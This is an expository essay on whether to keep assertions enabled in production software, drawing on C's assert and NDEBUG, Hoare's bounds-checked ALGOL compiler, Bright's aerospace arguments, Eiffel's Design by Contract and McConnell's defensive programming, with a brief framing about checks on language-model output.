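# Keeping assertions enabled in production software, and what the debate implies for checks on language-model output

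## What an assertion does and what happens when it is switched off

An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into a program, believing it always holds at that point. If the condition is false when the program reaches that point, the program has a bug. Herb Sutter's *GotW #97 Solution* (2021) traces the idea to John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine in 1947 and Alan Turing in 1949. Most widely used languages now offer assertions, and most let the programmer turn them off, typically in the version released to users.

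Programmers have disagreed since the 1960s about whether to switch assertions off in released software. Some consider them useful during development and a burden afterwards. Others keep them running in the released program because bugs survive testing. The same disagreement now comes up in software built on language models. Such software often tests a model's reply before acting on it, and someone has to decide what happens when the test fails.

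Programmers usually compile a program in two versions, a *debug build* for testing and a *release build* for users. A *live assertion* is one that still runs in the release build.

### One short program

This C program moves money from a customer's current account into savings. The line numbers are there for reference.

```c
 1  #include <assert.h>
 2  #include <stdio.h>
 3
 4  struct accounts { long current, savings, total; };
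 5
 6  void save(struct accounts *a, long amount)
 7  {
 8      assert(amount > 0 && amount <= a->current);     /* precondition  */
 9      long before = a->savings;
10      a->current -= amount;
11      a->savings += amount;
12      assert(a->savings == before + amount);          /* postcondition */
13      assert(a->current + a->savings == a->total);    /* invariant     */
14  }
15
16  int main(void)
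17  {
18      struct accounts a = { 500, 0, 500 };
19      long amount;
20      if (scanf("%ld", &amount) != 1 || amount <= 0 || amount > a.current) {
21          puts("Please enter an amount between 1 and 500.");
22          return 1;
23      }
24      save(&a, amount);
25      printf("Savings: %ld\n", a.savings);
26      return 0;
27  }
```

Line 8 is a *precondition*, something that must hold before a routine runs: `save` only makes sense for a positive amount that the current account can cover. Line 12 is a *postcondition*, which must hold after the routine has run. Line 13 is an *invariant*, which must hold throughout. Moving money neither creates nor destroys it, so the two balances always add up to the same total. (Between lines 10 and 11 they briefly don't. Sun Microsystems, the company that created Java, allows for such moments in its guide *Programming With Assertions*, and recommends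 checking an invariant just before each public routine returns.)

The `if` on line 20 and the assertion on line 8 apply the same rule to the amount. Line 20 validates outside input. If a customer with 500 in the account types 900, the program prints a polite message. The programmer expected such mistakes, and the program is working correctly. `main` rejects every bad amount before it calls `save`, so a bad amount at line 8 can only come from a programming mistake. Suppose a colleague later adds a monthly standing order that calls `save` directly, and forgets the check. The first time the order runs for 900 against a balance of 500, the assertion on line 8 fails and reveals the bug.

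Sutter, who led the C++ standards committee for many years, draws the same boundary, saying that an assertion is the wrong tool for checking that a remote computer is available or that a user typed something sensible. For Java, Sun drew the boundary at the public interface. Its example is a public routine that sets a screen's refresh rate. Because anyone may call the routine, it tests its argument with an ordinary `if` and throws a documented error if the value is invalid. It then passes the value to a private helper, which only asserts that the value is in range. The public check is part of the routine's contract with its callers, so it has to work whether or not assertions are enabled.

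The two kinds of failure also call for different reactions. A caller can deal with bad input, for instance by asking again. Sutter argues that a caller can do nothing useful with a failed assertion, because the program is now in a state that its design excluded and that the calling code wasn't written to handle either. The program should report the failure to a human developer, terminate and restart.

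A false assertion proves there is a bug somewhere, and sometimes the bug is in the assertion. In an example from Sun's guide, a programmer handles the numbers that leave remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 3, then asserts that any other number must leave remainder 2. The assertion fails for some negative numbers because Java's remainder can be negative.

### How C's `assert` works, and what NDEBUG removes

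In C, `assert` is a macro, a name that the preprocessor replaces with other text before compilation. The replacement text depends on whether another name, NDEBUG ("no debug"), is defined at that point.

When the preprocessor reaches `#include <assert.h>`, it looks for NDEBUG. The header never defines the name itself, under the Unix standard in The Open Group's *assert.h*, so the definition has to come from the programmer or from a build tool. If there is none, each `assert` becomes code that evaluates its condition. A true condition has no further effect. A false one makes the program print a message and call `abort`, which ends it on the spot. For the careless standing order, in the format that the Linux man-pages' *assert(3)* (2026) gives, the message would be:

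```
bank: bank.c:8: save: Assertion `amount > 0 && amount <= a->current' failed.
```

The message from a failed assertion contains the program name, file, line, routine and text of the condition, which often gives a developer enough information to start debugging.

If `NDEBUG` is defined, the preprocessor replaces every `assert` with `((void)0)`, an expression that does nothing, so the condition never reaches the compiler. The resulting program is the same as if lines 8, 12 and 13 had been deleted.

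Now the standing order goes through. The current account falls to −400, savings rise to 900, and the program reports savings of 900 with no error. This is a *silent failure*, a wrong result that the program passes on as if it were right. Even in the debug build, only the precondition would have caught it. The checks on lines 12 and 13 would have passed, because savings did go up by 900, and −400 plus 900 is still 500.

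Programmers usually define NDEBUG with a flag on the compiler's command line. In Harvey Mudd College's C++ course notes, the debug command has `-g`, which adds information for a debugger, and the release command has `-O3`, which optimizes for speed, and `-DNDEBUG`. The two release flags are independent, so a programmer can compile for speed and keep every assertion by leaving out `-DNDEBUG`.

CMake, which generates build instructions for many C and C++ projects, adds `-DNDEBUG` to release builds by default, which disables assertions. In *Add new Release With Asserts build mode*, an issue on CMake's tracker, a user called this "a really terrible design" and asked for a release mode that leaves assertions in. Java also disables assertions by default. The checks stay in the compiled file but do nothing unless someone starts the program with a switch that enables them. For critical systems, Sun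 supplied a few lines of code that prevent a class from loading if its assertions are off. Assertions are therefore probably off in many programs because nobody changed a setting, rather than because someone weighed the arguments.

The people who document assertions also disagree about whether to leave them on. Harvey Mudd tells its students that assertions have a negligible effect on the performance of most programs, but still presents their removal as a convenience of the release build. The manual for GNU's C library, which most Linux systems use, advises against removing them unless they slow the program significantly, because a "wise user would rather have a program crash, visibly," than receive nonsense with no sign of trouble.

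### Work that disappears with the check

Switching off an assertion removes its whole condition, including any side effects. GNU's manual gives the example `assert(++i > 0)`, which adds one to `i` and checks the result in the debug build but leaves `i` unchanged in the release build.

Real cases tend to look more innocent. In Sun's example, a programmer wants to remove null (empty) entries from a list called `names`, knows that there are some, and asserts that the removal succeeded:

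```java
assert names.remove(null);                    // wrong: the removal is inside the assertion

boolean nullsRemoved = names.remove(null);    // right: do the work first,
assert nullsRemoved;                          // then check the result
```

The first version works as long as the programmer tests with assertions on. With assertions off, the nulls stay in the list. According to Microsoft's *Examining ASSERT Statements*, the same mistake can make the release version of an application crash or return incorrect results even though the debug version runs without problems. The bug is hard to track down because programmers naturally go back to the debug build, where the code inside the assertion runs again and the fault disappears. The Linux manual page uses the programmers' word for such faults, "Heisenbugs".

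One remedy is Sun's second version above. Another is Microsoft's VERIFY macro, which evaluates its condition in both builds. A checking tool from the LLVM compiler project can also search source code for the mistake, as LLVM's *bugprone-assert-side-effect* describes. By default, however, the tool does not treat calls to ordinary functions as suspicious, because doing so can produce more false alarms. It could well miss a C++ counterpart of the `names.remove` error.

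Sun allowed one exception to the rule against side effects: an assertion may change data that only other assertions read. If a routine must leave an array unchanged, one assertion at the start can save a copy and another at the end can compare the array with it. Turning assertions off then removes both the copying and the comparison. By contrast, the variable `before` on line 9 of the bank program stays in the source of the release build, where it is unused because only the postcondition reads it.

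### Stop, report, ignore, assume

Deleting the check and crashing on failure are two of four things that a programmer can do with an assertion.

An assertion set to *stop* evaluates its condition and halts the program if the condition is false, as C's `assert` does when NDEBUG is not defined. One set to *report* evaluates the condition, logs any failure and lets the program continue. Sutter recommends at least reporting failures in released software when the developers want to learn which bugs got through testing. *A Time Series Analysis of Assertions in the Linux Kernel* (2024) uses the terms "hard" and "soft" for this distinction, which matters a good deal in an operating system.

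To *ignore* an assertion is to skip evaluating its condition, as NDEBUG does. To *assume* it is also to let the compiler rely on the condition being true.

In *Assertions Are Pessimistic, Assumptions Are Optimistic*, the computer scientist John Regehr writes that we assert something when we believe it but want to know if we are wrong, and assume it when we are so sure that we don't care what happens if it is false. An assumption can let the compiler produce faster code. For example, a computer can divide a non-negative number by 32 by shifting its binary digits five places to the right. C rounds negative results differently from a shift, so the compiler has to add instructions to correct them. When Regehr added the assumption that the number was not negative, the GCC compiler dropped the correction, reducing four instructions to two. Clang, the other compiler in the test, produced the same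 code as before.

If an assumption is false, the program's behaviour is *undefined*, meaning that the language sets no limit on what happens next. In one of Regehr's examples, a routine handles the values 0, 1 and 2, and the programmer promises the compiler that no other value will occur. The compiler therefore leaves out the instruction that would end the routine for other values. If the routine is then called with 7, the processor continues into whatever code comes next in memory.

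An assumption can also disable other safeguards. Suppose `save` had an extra line after line 10 that raised an alarm whenever the current account went below zero. If line 8 were an assumption, the compiler could infer that the balance is never negative there and delete the alarm.

Regehr also turned every assertion in Clang's own source code into an assumption. The resulting compiler was slower than one with no assertions. Regehr guessed that some conditions called functions that the optimiser could not safely remove, so the program still spent time evaluating those conditions but did nothing with the results.

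At the time, Regehr knew of no common language with a general "assume". C++ gained one in its 2023 standard, under the heading *Assumption attribute*. The program does not evaluate the condition, and its behaviour is undefined if the condition would have been false. The ordinary `assert` macro is still safer, because when NDEBUG is defined it ignores the condition and expands to the fixed text `((void)0)`. Krauss (2014), in *assert macro is overconstrained*, complained to the C++ committee that this fixed text was a lost opportunity to pass the condition to the optimiser. The committee closed the issue in 2023 without a change.

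A programmer can also follow an assertion with ordinary code that handles the same failure. In one of Sutter's examples, a routine asserts that its argument is not zero, and the next line returns an error value if it is. The assertion finds the bug during testing, and the error return limits the damage in a release build that no longer has the assertion.

### The two sides as Walter Bright set them out

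In 2008, members of comp.lang.c++.moderated, an online discussion group for C++ programmers, discussed at length whether to remove assertions from production code. In *Assertions in Production Code*, Walter Bright (2008), the designer of the programming language D, lists four arguments for removal and answers them.

The first argument for switching assertions off is speed. An assertion can take as long to run as the work it checks. Sun's guide gives the example of a routine that finds the smallest element of an unsorted list, where confirming the answer means going through the whole list again. Measured slowdowns in real programs vary widely. The second argument is that professionally written production code has no bugs left for the checks to find.

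The third argument concerns the crash itself. Ending the program may not be permissible, it may lose the customer's data, and it looks unprofessional. In a server that handles many customers at once, one failed assertion about one account would end every customer's session. The fourth argument is that the affected data may not matter. A wrong value in a counter that feeds only a statistics page is a bug, but hardly a reason to stop the program.

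Bright's answer comes from an earlier job designing flight control systems for airliners. Engineers there asked what would happen if each part failed, and kept revising the design until the aircraft could survive the total failure of any single part. They treated software the same way. Although many people had reviewed the code line by line, the engineers designed the system as though the software might cause a crash at any moment. They added self-checks and other computers that verified its answers. Bright writes that someone who claimed their software was so well designed and tested that it needed no checks in flight would not be working in aerospace.

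On this view, reliability comes from tolerating faults, and a system can't tolerate a fault it never detects. Bright compares checking for faults to the habit of a careful pilot, who measures the fuel with a stick before take-off because he doesn't trust the gauge.

As for the crash, Bright replies that a program can do more than stop when it finds a fault. It can abort before it does more harm, warn the user that the results are unreliable, save the work in progress, switch to a backup system, restart from a known good state, or enter a safe mode and wait for instructions. Bright prefers any of these to "going into an unknown state and praying". Of these, C's `assert` only aborts the program. For the others, someone must already have built the backup, the saved state or the safe mode.

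## Tony Hoare's ALGOL compiler and the life-jacket comparison

Long before Bright, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare argued for keeping checks on in production, and he could cite a commercial product as evidence. Hoare joined Elliott Brothers, a small London computer manufacturer, as a programmer in August 1960. The company soon asked him to design a programming language for its next machine. After an Easter 1961 course on ALGOL 60, a new language from an international committee, he and his colleagues decided to implement that instead.

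According to Our Computer Heritage's *Programming and software for the Elliott 800 series and 503 computers* (2011), three people wrote the compiler and ran their first ALGOL program on 15 February 1962. Customers received the compiler in mid-1963.

In his 1980 Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare set out the principles behind his ALGOL compiler. The first, "security", required the compiler to reject every program that broke ALGOL's grammar. Every program it accepted had to give either a result or an error message that made sense in terms of the ALGOL text, and none could ever "run wild". Hoare had met that problem in his first months at Elliott, when his machine-code test programs crashed and often overwrote the data he needed to find out why.

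### Two tests for every array access

An array is a numbered row of values, and a *subscript* is the number that selects one. An ALGOL programmer declares the lowest and highest subscripts an array allows. Programs compiled by the Elliott compiler checked a subscript against both bounds every time they used it.

*The ALGOL Compiler* (Baldwin, 2013) gives a short program for the Elliott 803 computer that shows what can go wrong without such a check. The program declares an array `y` with subscripts 1 to 12, fills it with the sines of 0 to 330 degrees in steps of 30, and prints each angle `x` next to its sine. Suppose a programmer tries to extend the table to 360 degrees by changing the loop's limit from 12 to 13, but forgets to lengthen the array.

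The computer finds an element by arithmetic: `y[i]` is `i − 1` cells after `y[1]`. The sum works as well for 13 as for 12, but the thirteenth cell belongs to something else. Elliott ALGOL gave each variable a fixed address in the computer's store, as Purvis (2004) explains in *Elliott 803 Algol 60 Compiler (reconstructed)*. Suppose that `x` happens to come right after the array:

| Store cell | Contents | Before the 13th sine | After the 13th sine |
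|---|---|---|---|
| 3000 | `y[1]` | 0 | 0 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 3011 | `y[12]` | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3012 | `x` | 360 | 0 |

The program overwrites the angle, 360 degrees, with its sine, 0. The last line of the printed table then gives the sine of 0 degrees instead of 360. The failure is silent, and it is hard to spot because the sine of 0 degrees is in fact 0.

A subscript further out of range could do more harm. The compiler, its supporting routines and the user's program shared about 8,000 memory cells, so such a subscript could overwrite an instruction. Hoare (1973) wrote in *Hints on Programming Language Design* that a single wrong bit in machine code can do unlimited damage, and that the cause can be unlimitedly difficult to trace. The program may fail much later, in a part that is correct.

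The Elliott check amounted to this:

```
if i < 1 or i > 12:   stop with an error message
otherwise:            store the value in cell 3000 + (i − 1)
```

Because the test comes before the write, the program stops while `x` is still 360. A postcondition would find the damage only after it had happened, and only if it checked the right cell. But the bounds check doesn't catch a write to `y[5]` that the programmer meant for `y[6]`, because the subscript is in range. The check protects the memory around the array, but does not ensure that the array's contents are right.

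A bounds check is in effect an assertion written by the compiler, since an out-of-range subscript always means a bug. Programmers can't forget to include it, as they can with a handwritten assertion. It also always takes two comparisons, whereas a handwritten assertion can take any amount of time to run.

Two comparisons still took a long time in 1962. According to the published notes on Hoare's 2009 talk, *Null References*, his first machine ran at under 2,000 operations per second, so the two tests added at least a millisecond to each array access. A program that went through a hundred-element array a hundred times would spend at least ten seconds on them. The tests also made compiled programs larger, although Hoare's second principle was to keep them small.

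### Who wanted the checks

Many years later, the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch off the checks in production runs. They unanimously said no. Hoare said in his Turing lecture that the customers already knew how often subscript errors occurred in production and how disastrous it could be to miss one.

This is fair evidence that people who had lived with the checks thought them worth the overhead. But it is one man's recollection, and he gives no count of the customers or the errors. Keeping the checks was also an easy choice for these customers because they had used them from the start, and had already gone through the painful stage of fixing a bug each time a check failed.

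FORTRAN users reacted very differently. Hoare's team also wrote a program that translated FORTRAN, then the leading language for scientific work, into ALGOL, and Hoare remembered it as a disaster. The translated programs stopped with a subscript error within milliseconds, and the users, who just wanted their code to run, would not use the translator.

Presumably those errors had been in the programs all along, and had either done no harm or done harm that nobody traced to them. To the users, the programs had worked until the checks were introduced. So it seems much easier to leave a check on than to turn it on later. A programmer testing a new program sees the failures one at a time, but in an old program they can appear all at once, to someone who may only be trying to get some work done.

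### The life jacket

The life-jacket comparison comes from *Hints on Programming Language Design*, which began as a keynote address at a conference in Boston in October 1973. Hoare judged languages by five qualities: simplicity, security, fast translation, efficient compiled code and readability. He used "security" to mean that the compiler should catch as many errors as possible, that the running program should detect the rest with little overhead, and that programmers should be able to explain the effects of any error without studying the machine.

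Hoare complained that many language designers ignored this and expected programmers to remove errors with a special "checkout" compiler, then switch to a standard compiler for production. Randell (1964) describes a similar pair of compilers for the KDF9, a computer made by English Electric. Programmers debugged their ALGOL with the Whetstone compiler and could then translate the finished program with the optimising Kidsgrove compiler. Today's debug and release builds divide the work similarly.

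Hoare had practical objections to using two compilers. One may be less reliable than the other. Even if both are reliable, nobody can guarantee they will give the same results, especially on a program with a subtle mistake. When the results differ, the programmer gets no help in finding out why. The debugging system may also be too slow or too large to use with big programs, which need it most.

Hoare's last objection was that programmers check carefully during debugging, when nobody trusts the results anyway, and then remove the checks for production, when a wrong result could be expensive or disastrous. He compared them to "a sailing enthusiast who wears his lifejacket when training on dry land" and takes it off when he goes to sea.

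Hoare also cared about speed. In the same paper, he accepts that cheaper hardware might justify losing ten or twenty percent of a program's speed, or even forty, but not half or more.

In the Turing lecture seven years later, Hoare repeated the argument, citing the customers' answer as evidence. He noted "with fear and horror" that language designers and users had still not learned the lesson, and said that in any respectable branch of engineering the law would long ago have required such elementary precautions. He used the life-jacket comparison again in the 2009 talk, this time with the sailor wearing the jacket for drills and taking it off when the ship was sinking.

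### How well the comparison holds

The comparison is right that errors do more harm in production than in testing. A wrong result during testing usually wastes some of the programmer's time, but in production somebody acts on it, so there is more reason to check it.

But unlike a life jacket on dry land, a check is very useful during testing. Each failure leads the programmer to a bug, and once the bug is fixed, the check has less to catch. Someone who favors removing checks in production can therefore argue that the program is safer by then than it was in testing. Elliott's customers would have disagreed, since they still saw subscript errors in production.

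Hoare later also replied that attackers look for the cases that testers miss. His example in the 2009 talk was `gets`, a C function that reads a line of input into an array without checking that it fits. A long enough line overwrites the memory after the array, and early viruses got into systems this way. Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, wrote that hackers exploit faults that no reasonable testing could ever remove, and put the estimated cost of some attacks at $4 billion each. For errors of this kind, passing tests is a poor predictor of how often the check will be needed.

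The bigger gap in the comparison is that a failed check in Elliott ALGOL ended the run, while a life jacket does not stop the boat. A closer match would be a motorboat's kill cord, which connects the driver to a switch and cuts the engine if the driver falls overboard. Kill cords save lives, but an engine that cuts out in a busy shipping lane is also dangerous.

A little algebra shows what is missing. Suppose that a check costs *c* per run, and that a run has probability *p* of containing an error that the check would catch. Let *L* be the loss if the error goes through, and *S* the loss if the program stops. The expected cost is *c* + *pS* with the check and *pL* without it, so a check that stops the program is worth having when

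*c* < *p*(*L* − *S*).

Hoare's argument is about *L*, which is larger in production than in testing. The sailor looks so foolish because *S* is close to zero for a life jacket. For a program, *S* may also be larger in production.

On the Elliott machines *S* was usually small. Baldwin describes the user putting a paper tape in the reader, and the program running and printing its results. If it stopped early, the user lost that run and had to wait for another turn, which in the early 1960s could mean the next day. That was annoying, but an ordinary calculation could wait. *L* had no obvious limit, because a stray write could change any number in the store. With those values the customers' answer makes sense, even on a slow machine.

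The calculation gives a different result for a server, where one failed assertion can end every customer's session. If *S* is greater than *L*, stopping is the wrong response no matter how little computation the check takes. The check need not be removed, though, because the program could report the failure and continue. That option is more attractive for a statistics counter than for an array subscript, because after a bad array write the program can no longer rely on anything in its memory.

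Under Hoare's definition of security, a result and an error message are both acceptable outcomes. That is reasonable for a language designer, who can't know what each program is for, but the person running a program knows its purpose and may need a result more than an error message.

### What Hoare found at Microsoft

In 1968 Hoare left Elliott for a university post in Belfast, and spent the next three decades studying assertions as a way to prove programs correct. If a programmer can prove that a condition always holds, the program doesn't need to test it at run time. In 1999 he returned to industry at Microsoft's research laboratory.

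Hoare was surprised to find that Microsoft's programmers used assertions all the time, but for finding bugs rather than for proofs. By 2003 the Office code contained more than a quarter of a million of them. Assertions let programmers run huge collections of tests overnight, unattended. When one failed, the system saved the state of the program for a programmer to examine the next morning. The first assertion to fail was usually close to the mistake, and it failed before a crash could destroy the evidence, a problem Hoare had faced in 1960.

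Assertions had other uses, which a team would keep even if it deleted every assertion from its release build. Later programmers read them to learn which properties a change must preserve. Automatic bug-finding tools used them to rule out suspected errors that could not happen, which reduced the number of false alarms.

Many teams removed assertions from their releases, partly for speed and partly because a diagnostic message would only confuse a customer in the middle of their work. Many other teams left them in. In their products, a failed assertion raised an exception, a signal that passes control to another part of the program, and the code there recovered in whatever way was reasonable for the customer. These teams thought it too risky for the program to continue normally in a state that nobody had expected or tested. Hoare recalled in 2009 that programmers at Microsoft removed the slower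 assertions before delivery.

The teams that shipped no assertions were doing what Hoare had ridiculed in 1973. He no longer ridiculed it and described their reasons fairly, but he still held that a team should ideally omit only the assertions it had proved. One product contained a quarter of a million assertions, so teams were far from achieving this.

Removing only the slow assertions departs less from Hoare's advice than removing them all. In 1973 he had asked for errors to be detectable at run time with little computation, and had in mind checks like the two comparisons on a subscript. An assertion that searches a whole list takes more computation. But he had also warned about customers running a different program from the one that passed the tests, and removing even a few assertions makes the program slightly different.

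The teams that kept their assertions and recovered from failures went further than the 1973 advice. They reduced *S* in the inequality, but had to write recovery code to do so.

Java follows only part of Hoare's advice. It checks array subscripts as standard but leaves handwritten assertions off by default. In 2009, Hoare welcomed the subscript checks as a return to what Elliott had done decades earlier.

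## Eiffel: contracts, monitoring levels, and defensive versus offensive programming

In the 1980s the French computer scientist Bertrand Meyer designed Eiffel, a programming language in which assertions are part of each routine's published description. He called the method *Design by Contract*. (C++ adopted contracts of its own decades later, in C++26.)

### Who owes what to whom

Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explains contracts with the example of a Paris courier service. The customer must hand over a package of at most five kilograms, with no side longer than two metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side's obligation is the other side's benefit. The courier can refuse a package that is too heavy, and the customer doesn't have to meet any conditions beyond those listed.

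In software, the customer is the code that calls a routine, which Meyer terms the *client*, and the courier is the routine itself, the *supplier*. The precondition lists what the client owes, and the postcondition lists what the supplier owes in return. In Eiffel, a square-root routine might look like this:

```eiffel
root (x: REAL_64): REAL_64
        -- Square root of x
    require
        non_negative: x >= 0
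    do
        ...     -- compute Result, without testing x
    ensure
        close_enough: (Result * Result - x).abs <= 1.0e-12 * x
    end
```

The precondition follows `require` and the postcondition follows `ensure`. The postcondition allows a small error because computers round most square roots. An Eiffel tool can extract the contract without the code between `do` and `ensure`, so other programmers can see how to use the routine without reading how it works. Meyer's company, Eiffel Software, blames the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on the reuse of code without such a contract.

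A contract also establishes whose bug it is. The bug is in the client if `x` is negative, and in the supplier if `x` is acceptable but the result is wrong. In the bank program, a developer who saw the failed precondition on line 8 would look for the bug in the standing order that called `save`, not in `save` itself.

This works only if the contract is right. Meyer (1989), in *Writing Correct Software With Eiffel*, gives the example of a routine that finds a point where two circles cross. Its precondition is that the distance between the centres is no more than the sum of the radii. But if a small circle lies entirely inside a large one, the precondition holds even though the circles never meet, so the routine can't return a point that lies on both. By Meyer's rule, the failed postcondition is the supplier's bug. The programmer has to fix it by correcting the precondition, because no change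 to the code between `do` and `ensure` would help.

### Why the routine should not test again

Meyer requires a condition to appear either in the `require` clause or in an `if` inside the routine, never in both. He therefore forbids adding `if x < 0` to the body of `root` to catch callers who forget the precondition.

His main reason is complexity, which he considers the worst enemy of reliability. A redundant check adds code, which can have bugs too. If every routine and every caller tested for every possible mistake, the code that does the useful work would be hard to find among the tests.

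The routine may also lack the information needed to handle a bad value. Meyer's example is a stack, a list from which a program removes the most recently added item first. If a caller tries to remove an item from an empty stack, the cause could be a typing error, a damaged file or something else. The general-purpose stack code doesn't have the information to identify the cause, but the caller may well have it.

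Meyer argues that a precondition doesn't force every caller to repeat the same test, because a caller can guarantee a condition without testing it. For example, a caller that adds two squares and takes the root of the sum needs no test, because the sum can't be negative. If many callers do need a test and would all respond to a bad value in the same way, the contract is too narrow, and the programmer should move the test into the routine and drop the precondition. If each caller would respond differently, each needs its own test under any method.

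As in C and Java, none of this applies to users' mistakes. *ET*, Eiffel Software's official tutorial, leaves those to ordinary `if` statements. Meyer writes that a routine should be more tolerant the closer it is to the end user.

The rule is harder to follow when several processors share data. Suppose a caller checks that a queue has room and then adds an item. If another processor fills the queue between the check and the addition, the precondition is false even though the caller did everything the contract required. Meyer acknowledged this in 1992 and concluded that preconditions may need a different meaning in parallel programs.

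### From no checks to all checks

An Eiffel programmer can choose how many assertions run, separately for each class (a group of related routines and data). The tutorial lists five levels, each adding to the one before. The last column applies them to the bank program:

| Level | What the program checks as it runs | In the bank program |
|---|---|---|
| `no` | Nothing | Nothing |
| `require` | Preconditions, on entry to a routine | The amount is positive and the account can cover it |
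| `ensure` | Also postconditions, on exit | Savings rose by the right amount |
| `invariant` | Also class invariants, on entry and exit | The two balances add up to the total |
| `all` | Also assertions in the middle of routines and loops | Nothing further |

The default is `require`. Meyer reasons that programmers build new applications on libraries that others have already tested. The library's results are probably right, so checking its postconditions would catch few bugs. The new application is more likely to have bugs, and many of them will show up as bad arguments to library routines. Even a careless programmer who writes no contracts benefits from the ones in the library.

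The default level would catch the careless standing order, but not a mistake inside `save`, such as adding the amount to savings twice.

A failed assertion in Eiffel raises an exception. A routine may have a `rescue` clause that restores its data to a valid state and runs the routine again. If there is no such clause, or it ends without retrying, the failure passes to the caller. If no caller recovers, the program ends and prints a history of the failures.

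The default of `require` is somewhat misleading for a finished program. When a developer uses EiffelStudio, the main Eiffel development environment, to build the optimised version for users, a dialog asks whether to keep the assertions. According to an answer to the programmers' question *EiffelStudio finalize with contracts enabled*, ticking "Do not ask me again" makes EiffelStudio leave them out from then on. Kogtenkov (2021), answering the same question, used the command-line options `-finalize -keep` to build a finished program that still detected violations. A developer who ticked the box months earlier can therefore test with preconditions on and still deliver a program with no checks.

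### What to leave on after release, and the reply to Hoare

The tutorial advises turning monitoring off or lowering it to `require` for the final version. The choice depends on efficiency, the potential loss from mistakes, and how far the developers trust the product. These correspond to *c*, *L* and *p* in the last section's inequality. The advice omits *S*, the loss when a check stops the program.

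Meyer put it more strongly in 1989, writing that there is never a good reason to check less than everything, "except performance". Developers who are sure of their software may switch the checks off, but those checks then won't catch any bug that remains.

Neither of Meyer's articles gives a figure for how much assertions slow a program, but Eiffel's users clearly found the overhead a problem. Konrad, in *Assertion Settings*, writes that huge systems can't run with every assertion on, often not even during testing. One customer wrote on Eiffel Software's support site that it ran some of its more critical applications in production with preconditions on, and asked the company to strip out the unused checks because they made the program larger.

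Another request came closer to Hoare's position. In *Finalized preconditions on 'item' and 'put' in SPECIAL*, axarosenberg (2014) asked for a way to discard every assertion in a finished program except the preconditions on `item` and `put`. These routines read and write one element of `SPECIAL`, Eiffel's basic array storage. The change would leave only the subscript checks, which is roughly what Elliott's customers had in 1963.

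Meyer names Hoare as a major influence, but neither article directly answers the life-jacket comparison. His closest reply is that the first question is how to write correct software, and what happens when an assertion fails is secondary. In his view, a contract helps with the first question even if no program ever evaluates it. The tutorial adds that every assertion holds in a program without bugs, so switching assertions off does not change the results.

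That is true, but Hoare was talking about programs with bugs, like those of Elliott's customers. Meyer mostly agrees with Hoare on this point, since he accepts only speed as a reason for removing checks and his compiler keeps preconditions by default.

Meyer's ban on repeated tests makes the choice of monitoring level at release more important, though. An ordinary `if` in the routine stays in every build, but if a precondition replaces it and monitoring is set to `no`, the released program has no test in the routine and perhaps none in the caller. In 1989 Meyer answered that systems designed to tolerate faults should rely on Eiffel's run-time monitoring. That seems right, but a team that follows his advice about redundant tests and then switches monitoring off can't expect the same protection.

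### The root of a negative number

Two other styles are common. *Defensive programming* means writing code that tolerates bad values, for instance by substituting a default. *Offensive programming* means writing code that fails at once and visibly on an internal error, so that somebody finds the bug. In C, the two versions of the square-root routine might be:

```c
double root_defensive(double x)
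{
    if (x < 0) return 0;        /* carry on with a harmless value */
    return sqrt(x);
}

double root_offensive(double x)
{
    if (x < 0) abort();         /* stop, in every build */
    return sqrt(x);
}
```

Suppose a program measures an instrument's steadiness by calculating the standard deviation of its readings. It subtracts the square of the average from the average of the squares, then takes the square root. For readings of 2, 4 and 6, the subtraction gives 18.67 − 16 = 2.67, and the root is 1.63. If a programmer reverses the subtraction, the square-root routine receives −2.67.

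The defensive version returns 0. The program then reports that the readings did not vary, and somebody may conclude that the instrument is perfectly steady. This silent failure is a bad one because 0 is a believable answer. The defensive version would also return 0 for every other set of readings that vary.

With the contract in place and monitoring at its default level, the program raises an exception labelled `non_negative` on the first such set of readings, and the developer knows to look at the caller. With monitoring off, the outcome depends on how the routine computes roots. A routine that keeps improving a guess until its square is close to `x` would never find one, and might run forever.

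The offensive version stops the program on a negative number under any build settings. It finds the bug as quickly as the contract does, and still finds it after release. But it gives the caller no chance to recover, and other programmers have to read the code to learn that negative numbers are forbidden.

Now suppose the subtraction is the right way round and the readings are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The answer should be 0, but rounding in double-precision arithmetic makes the difference about −1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸. The defensive routine returns the correct answer, 0, while the offensive one ends the program because of an error in the eighteenth decimal place.

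The square-root routine can't distinguish a reversed subtraction from a rounding error. Checking the size of the negative number wouldn't work for readings measured in billionths, because a reversed subtraction would also give a tiny result. The programmer who writes the caller knows the size of the readings and can replace a tiny negative difference with 0 before calling the routine. Meyer's point about the stack applies here too, and I think the example favours the contract, provided that the precondition stays enabled.

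Meyer found a worse version of the square-root routine in a textbook on Ada, a language often used in military systems. He remarked that a typical use for square roots in Ada was calculating the path of a missile. Given a negative number, the textbook's routine printed a message and returned normally to its caller.

### Defensive against offensive

In 1989, Meyer attacked redundant checks under the heading "Defensive Is Offensive", using "offensive" to mean objectionable. The best-known case for the other side is in the chapter "Defensive Programming" of Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete*. The chapter takes its name from defensive driving, in which drivers assume that others may do something dangerous and avoid getting hurt even when the others are at fault. McConnell argues that a routine should likewise survive bad data, even if another routine is to blame.

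Like Sutter, McConnell distinguishes expected external errors, such as bad input, from preventable internal ones, and reserves assertions for the internal ones. To keep the two apart, he suggests a *barricade*, which extends Sun's pattern of a public check and private helper to a whole program. He compares it to an operating theatre, where staff sterilise everything before it enters. Meyer could accept most of this, but he and McConnell disagree about bugs inside the barricade.

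McConnell would often assert a condition and then handle its failure anyway, and he gives Microsoft Word as an example of a program that does both. Several teams may work on a program like Word over ten years, in different places and to different standards, and no one can expect testing to find every bug in millions of lines of code. Meyer's method relies on each programmer knowing the contracts and keeping to them. Many routines in an old program have no written contract, and Meyer concedes that defensive programming may be the only reasonable approach without contracts.

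The case for defensive code is strongest when a wrong value does little harm and stopping the program does a lot. If a video game gets an invalid colour for a few pixels, it can reuse the previous colour, and the next screen update will correct it within a second. Few players would prefer a crash. Similarly, a thermometer program that takes a hundred readings a second can skip a bad one.

But McConnell would not do the same with an X-ray image, where a wrong pixel could mislead a doctor. And if the software for a radiation machine receives a bad dose value, he wants it to shut down, because no substitute is safe. He calls this a choice between *robustness*, which means keeping the program running even if some results are inaccurate, and *correctness*, which means giving no result rather than a wrong one. In the inequality, *L* is tiny for the game and enormous for the radiation machine.

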